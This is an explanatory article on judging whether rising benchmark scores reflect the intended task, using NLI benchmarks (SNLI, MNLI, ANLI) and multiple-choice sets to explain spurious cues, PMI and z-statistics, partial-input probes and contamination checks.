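# How to tell whether benchmark progress reflects learning the intended task

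## What a rising benchmark score can mean

A benchmark in machine learning is a fixed set of questions with agreed answers. Researchers run a model on the questions and compare the share it gets right with the scores of earlier models and of people. Once the best models come close to the human score, someone usually builds a successor benchmark, which tests the same task and either replaces the earlier benchmark or makes it harder.

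Claims that models understand language or images better than they used to often rest on benchmark scores, which can conflict. In *DQI*, Mishra, Arunkumar and colleagues (2020) described a model A that surpasses humans on benchmark B but fails on the similar benchmarks C, D and E. They attributed this to "spurious bias" in B, meaning unintended correlations between questions and answers, which the model had exploited. A model rebuilt to solve B through E may still fail on the next benchmark, so researchers need to quantify how successive benchmarks differ. To do this, Mishra and colleagues proposed the Data Quality Index (DQI), a set of formulas that rates a language dataset from its text and labels.

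Real models can score well on one benchmark and no better than chance on another for the same task. In *Adversarial NLI* (2019), Nie, Williams and colleagues trained RoBERTa, then one of the strongest language models, on two benchmarks of sentence understanding. It scored 92.6% and 90.8% on held-out questions from those benchmarks, but 31.1% on a third benchmark for the same task, where guessing would have given 33%.

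### Cues and shortcuts

The intended task is the ability a benchmark's makers meant its score to measure. A spurious cue is a feature of the data that predicts the correct answer but is not part of the intended task. A shortcut is a way of answering that relies on spurious cues and fails when they are absent or reversed.

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, illustrated this with a toy problem. They trained a small neural network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. Every star in the training pictures was at the top right or bottom left, and every moon was at the top left or bottom right. The network classified new pictures of the same kind accurately, but when they broke the link between position and category, its accuracy fell to the level of guessing. It had learned to use location, whereas a person would have used shape.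 They also describe a medical case in which a classifier detected pneumonia well on X-rays from several hospitals but surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan, and based its predictions largely on that hospital's pneumonia rate.

The worry goes back at least to *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias* (Torralba and Efros, 2011). Torralba and Efros trained a classifier to guess which of twelve image collections a photograph came from. Most of the collections' makers had aimed for as much variety as possible, so this should have been very hard, but the classifier got 39% right, against 8% for chance. They also trained car classifiers on each of six datasets and tested them on the other five. Average precision, which measures how well a classifier ranks real cars above everything else, fell from 53.4% on the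 dataset used for training to 27.5% on the others. Torralba and Efros saw a "vicious cycle" in the history of their field, in which researchers reject a dataset for its biases and then build a new one with much the same biases in a different form.

In their results, a classifier for people trained on ImageNet scored higher on other datasets (33.9%) than on ImageNet itself (20.7%), because two of the other datasets were very easy. A change in score between datasets therefore reflects both what the model learned and how hard the new items are.

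### The running example: three benchmarks for one task

In natural language inference (NLI), a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and picks one of three labels. Entailment means the hypothesis must be true if the premise is, contradiction means it must be false, and neutral means it could be either.

In an invented example, the premise is "A woman is riding a bicycle along a canal", the hypothesis is "The woman has never ridden a bicycle", and the label is contradiction. Someone who sees only the hypothesis can still guess the label if most hypotheses containing "never" in this dataset are labelled contradiction. But if the premise is changed to "A woman is about to ride a bicycle for the first time in her life", the label for the same hypothesis becomes entailment, and the guess is wrong. This cue is realistic, since Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or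 Memorisation?*, name negation words such as "not", "no" and "never" as the strongest cues in the hypotheses of the second benchmark below.

*A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015) introduced the first of the three, the Stanford corpus, or SNLI. Crowdworkers read the caption of a photograph and wrote one caption that was definitely true of the same photo, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. This kept the labels balanced, and also meant that the writers knew the label before writing each sentence.

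Within two years the best models were a few points below human accuracy. Williams, Nangia and Bowman also thought captions were too narrow, because they describe concrete scenes in which tense, belief and modality ("should", "might") hardly matter. *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (2017) presents their Multi-Genre corpus, MNLI, which keeps the writing procedure but draws its premises from ten genres, including telephone calls, government reports and fiction. The third benchmark, Adversarial NLI (ANLI), by Nie and colleagues, uses passages of several sentences as premises. Its writers had to find hypotheses that a current model would get wrong, in three rounds with a stronger model each time.

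Since benchmarks differ in how many answers they offer, raw accuracies don't compare well. Chance-corrected accuracy rescales them so that guessing gives 0 and perfection gives 1:

(accuracy − chance) / (1 − chance)

RoBERTa's accuracy of 0.908 on MNLI, which has three labels, becomes (0.908 − 0.333) / (1 − 0.333) = 0.86 after correcting for chance. The correction matters most when the number of options changes. For example, 85% on a two-way choice and 80% on a three-way choice both come to 0.70.

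| Benchmark | Premises | Sentence pairs | RoBERTa trained on SNLI and MNLI | Chance-corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | Photo captions | 570,000 | 92.6% | 0.89 |
| MNLI | Ten genres of speech and writing | 433,000 | 90.8% | 0.86 |
| ANLI | Longer passages, mostly from Wikipedia in rounds 1 and 2 | 169,000 | 31.1% | −0.03 |

### Why an ordinary test set cannot expose a shortcut

Researchers usually make a test set by shuffling the collected items and holding some back, so the test items follow the same distribution as the training items and contain the same cues. Geirhos and colleagues point out that at least three rules solve such a test in the star-and-moon problem: classify by shape, by location, or by the number of white pixels (the moons are smaller). Adding more test pictures of the same kind can't show which rule a model uses. Moving the objects makes the location rule fail,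 and varying their size makes the pixel rule fail. Exposing a shortcut therefore requires test data from a different distribution, in which the cue that the shortcut relies on has changed.

MNLI's "mismatched" test set changes the genre of the text but keeps cues that help a model guess the label without reading the premise. Williams and colleagues built the set from five of the ten genres, which they kept out of the training data. ESIM, a leading model of the time, scored 72.3% on the familiar genres and 72.1% on the new ones. Such similar scores can reflect shared cues rather than good generalisation, because the hypotheses in both sets came from the same procedure. Nie and colleagues later trained RoBERTa on the hypotheses alone, and it scored 62.0% on both sets.

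Researchers disagree somewhat about how far to go in making tests hard for current models. Geirhos and colleagues want a good test to have a well-defined intended solution and to be one that most current models struggle with. Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, object to test sets that researchers build adversarially. They argue that these sets guarantee poor performance by current models and end up obscuring the abilities the test should measure. In ANLI, for example, the model that the writers tried to fool in round 1 scores 0% on the round 1 test set, because that set contains only items it got wrong. Random guessing would get a third of them right, so a score far below chance reflects how the items were selected and is little evidence of how hard they are.

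### Five things that can move a score

When a model scores lower on a successor benchmark, the successor's makers tend to say that the old benchmark overstated the model's ability. That is one of at least five possible explanations, and each has a counterpart for rising scores.

| What differs | Why a score falls on a successor | Why a score rises over time |
|---|---|---|
| Intended task | The items demand more of the ability | Models have more of the ability |
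| Spurious cues | The items contain fewer or weaker cues | Models exploit the cues better |
| Distribution | The items are less like the training data | The training data have become more like the items |
| Labels | More official answers are wrong or disputable | Makers correct the answers, or models pick up annotators' habits |
| Contamination | Fewer test items occur in the training data | More test items occur in it |

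(Contamination is the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data.)

The first two explanations are hard to separate in the progression of NLI benchmarks from SNLI to MNLI to ANLI. MNLI's premises average 22 words, compared with 14 in SNLI, and ANLI's are whole paragraphs with dates and quantities to track, so the intended task got harder. The cues also got weaker. A partial-input test withholds an essential part of the input and measures how well the answers can still be predicted. The shortcut accuracy is the held-out accuracy of a model trained on that partial input. For RoBERTa trained on only the hypotheses of SNLI and MNLI, Nie and colleagues report 71.8% on SNLI and 62.0% on MNLI. The same model, which was not trained on ANLI, gets about a third of ANLI's examples right.

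Training data can change which of two benchmarks is harder for a model, even when the test items stay the same. ESIM scored 86.7% on SNLI and about 72% on MNLI when trained on each benchmark's own data, which makes MNLI look harder. But when trained only on MNLI, it scored 60.7% on SNLI, lower than its score on MNLI.

Wrong labels limit how high any score can go. In *Lost in Inference*, Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues (2024) examined 40 MNLI items that Llama 3.1 405B, a large language model, had supposedly got wrong, and found some room for interpretation in every one. For one item, 31 of 100 human annotators chose the model's answer. So the last few points on MNLI may mostly measure agreement with a particular set of annotators. But label problems can't explain the 60-point gap between ANLI and MNLI, because an expert linguist flagged only 3–4% of ANLI's development items as ambiguous or debatable.

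The evidence for contamination is thin here, even though MNLI is old and widely copied. Madaan and colleagues trained two models from scratch and found virtually no score inflation from test items that overlapped with the training text. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis searched the public training text of an earlier generation of the OLMo models and found the premises of 72% of the items in the first round of ANLI, MNLI's successor, against 21% for MNLI. If anything, ANLI's source texts were more exposed. The search rarely found long hypotheses from either benchmark. Nobody outside the company can run this check on models whose training data are secret.

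ANLI also shows how a large gain can mean less than it seems to. When Nie and colleagues added ANLI's own training data and another dataset to RoBERTa's training mixture, its score rose from 25.4% to 48.9% on round 2 and from 22.1% to 44.4% on round 3. But a RoBERTa trained on the same mixture without ever seeing a premise scored 46.3% and 42.8%. Nie and colleagues take this to show how difficult the test items are, which is plausible, and it doesn't prove that the full model ignored the premises. Still, a gain that a model can nearly match without seeing the premises is poor evidence of better inference. On round 1, the full model scored 73.8% and the premise-blind one 49.7%, so the full model was clearly making some use of the premises there.

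Scores on ANLI have kept rising since. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis measured 75.2% for Qwen3.8-27B, averaged over the three rounds, with no ANLI examples in the prompt. The table above applies to this score too.

### Three questions about a cue

Geirhos and colleagues distinguish the shortcut opportunities in a dataset from the decision rule a model learns. For measurement, it helps to ask separately whether a cue is present in the data, whether a model can learn it, and whether the model being evaluated uses it. People often treat an answer to one of these questions as an answer to all three.

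Whether a model can learn a cue depends on the kind of model as well as on the data. In the star-and-moon data, location predicts the category perfectly, and the fully connected network learned to use it. A convolutional network could not have done so, because it is designed to process every part of an image in the same way.

Nor does a learnable cue show that a given model lacks the ability. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis tested eight large language models on newly written NLI items that none of them could have seen, some in MNLI's style and some written to avoid its best-known cues. On the cue-free items the models scored 93–98%, so they could evidently draw the inferences unaided. Then the experimenters deleted all the nouns. The models kept 50–75% of their above-chance performance on the MNLI-style items and only 37–57% on the cue-free ones. The same models could do the task and could also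 lean on the cues when the sentences no longer made sense. (The new items were easier than MNLI, and most had only one human annotator, so the contrast is more trustworthy than the exact figures.)

Someone comparing two benchmarks can start by writing down the intended task and rereading a sample of items with their official answers, since wrong labels distort every later number. They can then search the text for words and other features that predict the label. This takes little effort and needs no model, but it misses cues that predict the label only in combination. They can look for those by training a model on part of the input and measuring how far above chance it scores. After that, they can run the same models on both benchmarks, with the same training data and chance-corrected scores, and check for contamination where the training data are open.

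The model whose score prompted the question is worth testing only after these steps, by removing or reversing the cues they uncovered and checking whether its answers follow the cue or the task. This test comes last because you need to know that a word such as "never" is a cue before you can write an item where it points to the wrong answer.

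## Testing single words and features for links to the answer

The cheapest search for spurious cues needs only a dataset's items, their official answers and some counting. It goes like this:

1. List candidate features. Every word in the dataset is the usual start, followed by pairs of adjacent words, sentence length, and the number of words that two parts of an item share. Mishra, Arunkumar and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey of Parameters Associated with the Quality of Benchmarks in NLP*, drew on 77 papers to list 68 possible indicators of bias, which makes a useful checklist.
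2. Count the items that contain each feature, and split the count by label.
3. Test whether the split differs from the label shares in the whole dataset by more than chance would explain.
4. Correct for the number of tests. At a 1% significance level, 28,000 words with no link to the label would still produce about 280 false alarms.
5. For each feature that survives, report how often it goes with its label and its coverage, the share of items in which it could help a guesser.

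Researchers have used several statistics for this, and a word can rank near the top on one and near the bottom on another.

### Pointwise mutual information

Pointwise mutual information (PMI) compares how often a word and a label occur together with how often they would if they were independent:

PMI(word, label) = log [ p(word, label) / (p(word) × p(label)) ]

The fraction equals the label's share of items with the word, divided by the label's share of all items. PMI is therefore 0 when the word carries no information about the label. Suppose three labels are equally common and a word appears with one of them half the time. Its PMI with that label is log(0.50 / 0.33), or 0.41 with natural logarithms. A word that always appears with one label has a PMI of log 3, or 1.10, the maximum in this case.

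But a word that occurs only three times in the dataset, each time under the same label, also gets the maximum PMI. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) dealt with this in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* by adding 100 to each word's count under each label. The rare word's counts become 103, 100 and 100, and its PMI drops to about 0.02. A word with counts of 450, 225 and 225 keeps most of its PMI, which is 0.32 after the change.

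They ranked the words in the hypotheses of SNLI and MNLI this way, and the lists seem to show how crowdworkers save effort. Entailed hypotheses contain generic words such as "animal", "instrument" and "outdoors", which probably replaced "dog", "guitar" and "beach" in the premise. They also contain vague quantities such as "some", "at least" and "various". Neutral hypotheses add details that the premise doesn't settle, with words such as "tall", "sad", "favorite" and "because". Contradictions contain "nobody", "no", "never" and "nothing", and also "sleeping", which contradicts any activity. "Cat" also appears in contradictions, probably because so many of the photographs show dogs. Some of these habits may come from the instructions, since SNLI's guidelines illustrated entailment by turning two dogs running through a field into animals outdoors.

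Features other than single words also predict labels. Neutral hypotheses in SNLI have a median length of 9 words, while 60% of entailed ones have 7 or fewer. Every word of the hypothesis appears in the premise in 8.8% of entailed pairs, compared with 0.2% of other pairs. Length is a weaker cue in MNLI.

No single word covers much of SNLI or its successor, MNLI. Of the five words with the highest PMI for contradiction, the most frequent occurs in 3.2% of contradictions in SNLI and 7.6% in MNLI. The figure is higher for MNLI even though classifiers that see only the hypothesis do worse on it overall, so comparing the first few entries of two word lists can give the wrong idea of which benchmark has more cues.

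### Productivity and coverage

PMI doesn't directly measure how much a cue can raise a model's score. In *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*, Niven and Kao (2019) defined measures that come closer, for the Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task. Each item in this benchmark gives a claim, a reason for it, and two candidate warrants. A warrant is the unstated assumption that links a reason to a claim. In one item, the claim is that Google is not a harmful monopoly, and the reason is that people can choose not to use it. The correct warrant is that other search engines don't redirect to Google, and the wrong one is that they all do.

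For any cue, such as the word "not":

- applicability = the number of items in which the cue occurs in one warrant but not the other
- productivity = the share of those items in which the warrant with the cue is correct
- coverage = applicability / the total number of items

A cue is worth using if its productivity exceeds chance, which is 50% here. "Not" was the strongest single word they found:

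| Split | Productivity of "not" | Coverage of "not" |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 65% | 66% |
| Validation | 62% | 44% |
| Test | 52% | 77% |
| All | 61% | 64% |

A guesser who follows the cue where it applies and picks at random elsewhere beats chance by coverage × (productivity − chance). Over the whole dataset, following "not" adds 0.64 × 0.11, or about 7 points of accuracy. On the test items, it adds only 0.77 × 0.02, or about 1.5 points. The gain from a cue can differ this much between splits of the same benchmark, so it is worth computing for each split.

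BERT, then a new language model, reached 77% on the test items in the best of 20 runs, about 3 points below untrained people. The word "not" can't account for that score on its own, but Niven and Kao also found many weaker cues that BERT could combine, including "is", "do", "are" and pairs such as "will not". When they trained BERT on the warrants without the claim or the reason, its best run still reached 71%.

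They then balanced the cues by adding a copy of each item with the claim negated and the correct answer switched, so that every word in the warrants appeared equally often with right and wrong answers. BERT, trained on the original data, now peaked at 53% accuracy and averaged 50%.

Niven and Kao concluded that BERT had learned nothing about argument comprehension. This is fair for BERT trained on the original 1,210 training items, but it leaves open what the model could learn from better data. (Training on the balanced items did lift it above chance. They put this down to other regularities that hold across claims and warrants, so balancing had not removed every cue.)

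*The Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task* (2017), which introduced the benchmark, reported that neural models failed to beat guessing in one configuration, and presented this as support for the view that the words alone can't solve the task. But a weak model's failure is poor evidence that a dataset has no cues, because a stronger model may find them.

### The competency z-statistic

A high productivity can be luck if the cue is rare. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, proposed a single test that takes account of both how often a word occurs and how far it leans towards a label:

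z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀) / n)

Here n is the number of times the word occurs, p̂ is the share of those occurrences that have a given label, and p₀ is the share expected if the word carried no information about the label (1/3 for SNLI). The denominator is the typical size of a chance deviation, so z is the difference between p̂ and p₀ in units of that size.

The choice of p₀ rests on a strong assumption. Gardner and colleagues define a competency problem as one in which no single feature carries any information about the label, and they argue that language understanding should be tested on such problems. "Amazing" usually appears in favourable film reviews, but it can also be negated or sarcastic, so a competent reader works out the meaning from the whole sentence. On this view, all links between single features and labels count as spurious, and a model that learns to link "amazing" with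 praise has learned about word frequencies in reviews.

They also modelled how the links arise. In their model, a writer draws items from an unbiased pool with two labels and rejects a fraction r of the items that combine a certain word with the first label. Before the rejections, half the items with the word have the second label. Afterwards, the share is 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5(1 − r)), which simplifies to 1 / (2 − r). With r = 0.5 the share is 67% however many items the writer produces, so collecting more data the same way makes the bias easier to detect but doesn't reduce it.

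They tested all 28,000 words in SNLI. They used the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests, so a word needs a z of about 5 to count as linked to a label. A great many words passed, including very common ones that lean only slightly toward one label. "For" and "to" had the highest z for neutral, and "there" had the highest for entailment. Such words would rank far lower by PMI.

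Slight links between single words and labels still affected a model's predictions. Gardner and colleagues gave a model trained on SNLI single words with no other text. For each label, they compared the 50 words with the highest z and the 50 with the lowest. The high-z words raised the model's probability for the label by 14.7 points for entailment, 12.5 for contradiction and 7.9 for neutral. They warn that one-word inputs are very unnatural and may not reflect how the model treats the same words in a sentence.

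### Why z cannot compare benchmarks of different size

If a word occurs 900 times and appears with one of three labels half the time, z = (0.500 − 0.333) / √(0.333 × 0.667 / 900), which is about 10.6. If it occurs only 100 times, z is about 3.5.

| Occurrences | Share with the label | PMI | z | Share needed to reach z = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50% | 0.41 | 3.5 | 57% |
| 900 | 50% | 0.41 | 10.6 | 41% |
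| 10,000 | 50% | 0.41 | 35.4 | 36% |

The cue is equally strong in every row, so a model that relied on it would be right equally often. But after correcting for 28,000 words, the test flags the cue at 900 occurrences and does not flag it at 100. At 10,000 occurrences, the test would flag even a word that appears with its label only 36% of the time, which would barely help a model.

Counting the words the test flags therefore favours the smaller benchmark. SNLI is more than three times the size of ANLI, so ANLI would probably have fewer flagged words even if its writers had the same habits. Gardner and colleagues saw this within SNLI, where a random 24% of the data had many fewer flagged words than the full dataset.

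A fair comparison uses coverage along with the share with the label, or that share's distance from chance. If the word above occurs in 10% of the items in both benchmarks, it contributes 0.10 × 0.167, or 1.7 points, in each. Confidence intervals show how precisely each benchmark's share is known. A share of 50% has a margin of plus or minus about 10 points with 100 occurrences and about 3 points with 900. Another option is to randomly reduce the larger benchmark to the size of the smaller one before testing. Gardner and colleagues did this when they compared a filtered version of SNLI with the original.

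### When an informative word is not a spurious cue

Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, objected to treating all links between single features and labels alike. Suppose "pizza" and "amazing" both go with positive sentiment in a collection of reviews, and consider the sentence "the pizza was amazing". It is easy to imagine reviewers who dislike pizza, but much harder to imagine reviewers who use "amazing" as an insult. Replacing "pizza" with "movie" leaves the sentiment unchanged, whereas replacing "amazing" with "greasy" reverses it. A label is counterfactually invariant to a feature if changing only that feature never changes the correct label. Here, the sentiment label is invariant to the subject of the sentence but not to the adjective.

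Eisenstein built a toy grammar to show where such links come from. Each sentence has a subject, a verb that may be negated, and an adjective, and only the verb and the adjective determine the sentiment. A word can then predict the label for three reasons:

- Reviewers praise pizza more often than sushi, so the subject predicts sentiment.
- Negated verbs are more common in one kind of review than in the other, so negation predicts sentiment.
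- Negation isn't perfectly balanced, so the adjective predicts sentiment.

The last of these can arise without bias from anyone. If one in ten positive reviews and one in ten negative reviews use a negated verb, "delicious" goes with praise 90% of the time. Half of all sentences would have to be negated for no word to predict the label, and "not disappointing" would then be as common in positive reviews as "delicious". Natural text is far from this balance, and a larger grammar adds more such conditions, so real datasets will almost never satisfy the competency assumption.

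Balanced counts also don't show that a word is irrelevant. In the perfectly balanced version of the toy grammar, neither the verb nor the adjective predicts the sentiment on its own, but changing either one reverses it.

Gardner and colleagues found a case of this kind. They also tested whether pairs of a verb and a preposition predict which word a phrase attaches to, and "have" with "of" was a strong predictor. They accept that this is not an artifact, because an "of" phrase hardly ever attaches to "have" in English.

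The assumption is still useful for screening. Eisenstein argues that any link that is spurious in the causal sense must violate it, though many violations are harmless. He also accepts its main motivation, which is that a model that relies on negation being rare will do badly on text where negation is common. The test can therefore produce a list of suspect features, which someone who knows the task has to review. The best features to remove are those that predict the label even though changing them would not change the correct answer.

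Negation in NLI doesn't fit this rule neatly, because deleting "never" from a hypothesis usually changes the correct label. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) argues that features like this, which the label really depends on, are the more common kind in language tasks, and that neither the competency assumption nor invariance holds for them. A course handout from Stanford CS224U still reasonably counts negation as an artifact. Although negation is a natural way to express a contradiction, someone could build a dataset in which it goes with the other labels, and people would have no trouble with it. *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021) adds that the link between negation and contradiction appears in crowdsourced data but disappears in text produced under more natural conditions.

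By that standard, a model is doing the task in the bicycle example when it interprets "never" in relation to the premise. It is using a spurious cue if it predicts a contradiction just because "never" often appears with contradictions in one dataset.

### Proposing cues automatically and testing them by intervention

Someone still has to think of the features to test, and single words are only one narrow kind. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) used a language model, GPT-4o, to propose features. They gave it batches of MNLI items without the labels and asked for surface patterns, each written as a line of code that returns true or false for any item. From 5,000 items they got 625 candidates, and 172 remained after they repaired faulty code and removed duplicates.

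They then tested each pattern against each label on 70% of the items, and retested the patterns that passed on the remaining 30%. To correct for multiple tests, they used the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the reported findings and is less strict than Bonferroni. They also required an odds ratio of at least 1.5, meaning that the odds of the label among items with the pattern had to be at least 1.5 times the odds among items without it. They kept the ten best patterns.

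Finally, they checked whether two trained models, BERT and RoBERTa, depended on these patterns. GPT-4o rewrote items to remove a pattern while keeping the correct label. The code confirmed that the pattern was gone, and a second language model checked the label. If the trained model's probability for the associated label then fell by more than 3 points on average, and the drop was statistically significant, they counted the pattern as one the model exploits. Five of the ten show the range of results:

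| Pattern | Label | Odds ratio | Coverage | Drop for BERT (points) | Item pairs | Exploited by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two shared words | Entailment | 3.5 | 88.5% | 15.0 | 106 | Both |
| Negation word in hypothesis | Contradiction | 2.9 | 31.6% | 7.9 | 421 | Both |
| Hypothesis over 1.5 times as long as premise | Neutral | 3.3 | 9.1% | 11.1 | 93 | Both |
| "Is", "are", "was" or "there" in premise, "no" or "none" in hypothesis | Contradiction | 5.4 | 4.2% | 6.8 | 78 | BERT |
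| "Always", "all" or "every" in premise, "never", "none" or "no" in hypothesis | Contradiction | 10.0 | 1.0% | 7.4 | 27 | Neither |

(Coverage in this table is the share of items *with that label* that contain the pattern. Niven and Kao's coverage is a share of all items, so the two aren't interchangeable.)

BERT exploited nine of the ten patterns and RoBERTa exploited six, and each model's result was the same in all three of its training runs. Both models learned from the same data, so counting cues in the data could not have revealed this difference.

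Ravuru and Srivastava also point to the pattern with the highest odds ratio, which neither model exploited, as a sign that models don't always use strong links in the data. They are right about this, but the pattern is weak evidence. BERT's drop of 7.4 points is about as large as for some of the confirmed patterns, and with only 27 pairs, the test had roughly a one-in-three chance of detecting an effect that size. RoBERTa's near-zero response to the "is"/"no" pattern, over 78 pairs, is better evidence.

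The results on film reviews fit Eisenstein's objection. The same procedure found ten sentiment-word patterns in each of two review datasets, with average odds ratios around 5. Thirteen of the 20 patterns had enough items to test on BERT, and BERT exploited none of them. Sentiment words predict the label because they express it. However, the rewrites had to preserve the sentiment, so a rewriter could swap "excellent" for another word of praise. An unchanged prediction shows only that the model doesn't depend on those particular words. Ravuru and Srivastava ran this check with one model and one training run.

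UNMASK's richer patterns improved on single words. In a dataset of online comments labelled toxic or harmless, mentions of groups such as Muslims or gay people are a known spurious cue. The ten words with the highest PMI were all insults, but UNMASK's patterns picked up six of the eight identity categories that annotators had marked.

Each measured drop is an upper limit on what one pattern contributes, because patterns that occur together were removed together. A rewrite can also change other things about a sentence. A human reviewer checked 50 of the accepted NLI rewrites and found that 5 did not strictly preserve the label. Each pattern also has to fit in a line of code, which excludes cues in a text's topic or style.

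## Testing how much can be answered from part of the input

A partial-input test leaves the search for cues to a model, which researchers often call a probe, so it can also find cues that nobody thought to list. The procedure has five steps:

1. Choose what to withhold. Nobody should be able to do the intended task without it. In NLI it can be the premise, and in a multiple-choice test the question.
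2. Give the rest to a model. Either prompt an existing model to guess, or train one on the incomplete items and their official answers.
3. Score the probe on items it did not train on. If the benchmark has no training set, train on half of the test items and score the other half, with near-copies of an item kept in the same half.
4. Correct the score for chance and work out its margin of error.
5. To compare two benchmarks, use the same probe, the same prompt and the same number of training items for both.

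Suppose a probe can determine the answers to a share s of the items and guesses among k options on the rest. Its expected accuracy is s + (1 − s)/k, and solving for s gives the chance-corrected accuracy. Real cues usually shift the odds a little on many items, so s summarises their total effect rather than the share of items that are flawed.

The margin of error matters most for small benchmarks. GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options, has only 198 items. If half are used to train a probe, 99 remain for testing, and a probe with no useful cues could easily score anywhere from 16% to 34% by chance.

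### Predicting the label from the hypothesis

Two groups ran this test on NLI in 2018. Gururangan and colleagues trained fastText, a simple classifier that ignores most of the word order, on the hypotheses alone. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues did the same with a neural sentence encoder in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, and found that it beat always guessing the most common label on several of ten datasets. If the hypotheses contained no cues to the label, a model that sees only the hypothesis should score about 33% on SNLI and MNLI. The table also includes later RoBERTa results from Nie and colleagues.

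| Probe that saw only the hypothesis | SNLI | MNLI | SNLI, chance-corrected | MNLI, chance-corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| fastText (Gururangan and colleagues) | 67% | 53% | 0.51 | 0.30 |
| Sentence encoder (Poliak and colleagues) | 69% | 55% | 0.54 | 0.33 |
| RoBERTa (Nie and colleagues) | 71.8% | 62.0% | 0.58 | 0.43 |

MNLI has weaker cues than SNLI whichever probe is used, but the gap is 14 points with fastText and 10 with RoBERTa. RoBERTa, a stronger model trained on hypotheses from both benchmarks, detected much more in MNLI than the older classifiers had, so a weak probe can make a successor benchmark look cleaner than it is.

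### Answering from the options alone

Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, applied the same idea to multiple-choice benchmarks. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small open language model, to pick the correct answer from the options alone, without seeing the question. They trained it on the benchmark's own training set or, if there wasn't one, on half of the test items.

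| Benchmark | Content | Shortcut accuracy | Chance | Chance-corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Exam questions in 57 subjects | 39% | 25% | 0.19 |
| MMLU-Pro | Successor to MMLU | 41% | 10% | 0.34 |
| HellaSwag | Likeliest continuation of a short text | 87% | 25% | 0.83 |
| GoldenSwag | Corrected subset of HellaSwag | 93% | 25% | 0.91 |
| TruthfulQA v2 | Questions that invite common misconceptions | 83% | 50% | 0.66 |
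| SuperGPQA | Machine-assisted expansion of GPQA | 34% | 10% | 0.27 |
| MMMU-Pro | Questions about images | 51% | 10% | 0.46 |

(On MMMU-Pro, the probe saw neither the question nor the image. GPQA itself, whose makers took explicit steps against this kind of guessing, did much better than SuperGPQA relative to chance.)

The raw scores for MMLU and MMLU-Pro are nearly equal, but the chance-corrected score rises from 0.19 on MMLU to 0.34 on MMLU-Pro. MMLU-Pro is also harder for models given the whole item. *BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) reports that ten language models averaged 79% on MMLU and 63% on MMLU-Pro, or 0.72 and 0.59 after correcting for chance. A successor can therefore be harder than the benchmark it replaces and still, after correcting for chance, be easier to answer from part of the input. The size of the increase from 0.19 to 0.34 is less certain, because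 Chandak and colleagues did not equalise the amount or source of training data across benchmarks.

GoldenSwag was meant to repair HellaSwag, but the trained probe scores 93% on it, compared with 87% on the original. For the HellaSwag score, Chandak and colleagues cite their results for DeBERTa, an older and smaller model, so the two scores may come from different probes, and I would put little weight on the six-point rise. But both scores are very high, which is enough to show that the repair did not remove the cues.

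Raw scores exaggerate how much of the revised TruthfulQA can be answered without reading the questions. Turner and Kurzeja (2025) showed that a decision tree, a short series of yes-or-no rules, gets almost 80% on the original without the questions, partly because the correct option was often the odd one out. TruthfulQA's makers then released a version with one wrong option per question, on which Qwen3-4B gets 83% without the questions. If the original had four options per question, as Chandak and colleagues describe it, correcting for guessing (so that chance is 0 and a perfect score is 1) gives about 0.73 for the original and 0.66 for the new version. The new version may be slightly better, but the comparison is limited because one score comes from a decision tree and the other from a language model.

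### Why machine-written wrong options may help a guesser

MMLU's questions come from exams written by people. MMLU-Pro used GPT-4 Turbo to add wrong answers, raising the number of options per question from four to ten. A typical question therefore has about four options from an exam and six from a language model, and the correct answer is one of the exam options.

A probe that learned only to tell the original answer options from the added ones could discard the six added options and guess among the other four, scoring 25% where chance is 10%. If it could also use MMLU's own cues to choose among those four, it would reach about 39%, close to the 41% that Qwen3-4B scored. A difference in writing style, combined with those cues, would therefore be enough to produce a similar score. This doesn't prove that the probe worked that way, because MMLU-Pro also changed the mix of questions.

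Two MMLU-Pro items that the probe answered correctly show what a cue can look like. In one, about what bacterial cells lack, the correct option lists six structures and every other option lists three. In the other, about a change in entropy, the correct option is "0" and every other option is a number with the unit J/K.

Scores for other machine-assisted benchmarks fit the same pattern. The probe reached 61% on an imitation of MMLU produced by YourBench, a tool that has a language model write both the questions and the options. None of these comparisons holds the questions fixed while changing who wrote the options, so machine authorship remains a likely but unproven cause.

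*SUREON* (2026), a benchmark about videos of surgery, comes closer to such an experiment. It compared several ways of writing wrong options by testing models on the question and options without the video. Accuracy was lowest when the wrong options came from a mixture of language models, at 40.1% with three wrong options and 27.7% with six, or 0.20 and 0.16 after correction for guessing. Mixing the sources probably helps because no single model's style then marks an option as wrong, but the text still contained a good deal of information about the answer.

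### Prompted and trained probes can disagree

Qwen3-4B scored 23% when Chandak and colleagues prompted it to guess from MMLU-Pro's answer options alone, and 41% after they trained it to do so. A prompted model can use only its general knowledge of tests and subjects. Training also teaches it patterns specific to one dataset, such as how GPT-4 Turbo phrases a wrong answer.

The two methods give opposite results on whether MMLU-Pro has more cue than MMLU. In *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters*, Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown (2025) prompted 27 models to think step by step about the options alone. After correcting for chance, they found MMLU-Pro harder to exploit than MMLU for all but two of the models without built-in reasoning, both from Mistral. For reasoning models, which developers train to write out a chain of thought before answering, MMLU-Pro was often but not always harder to exploit.

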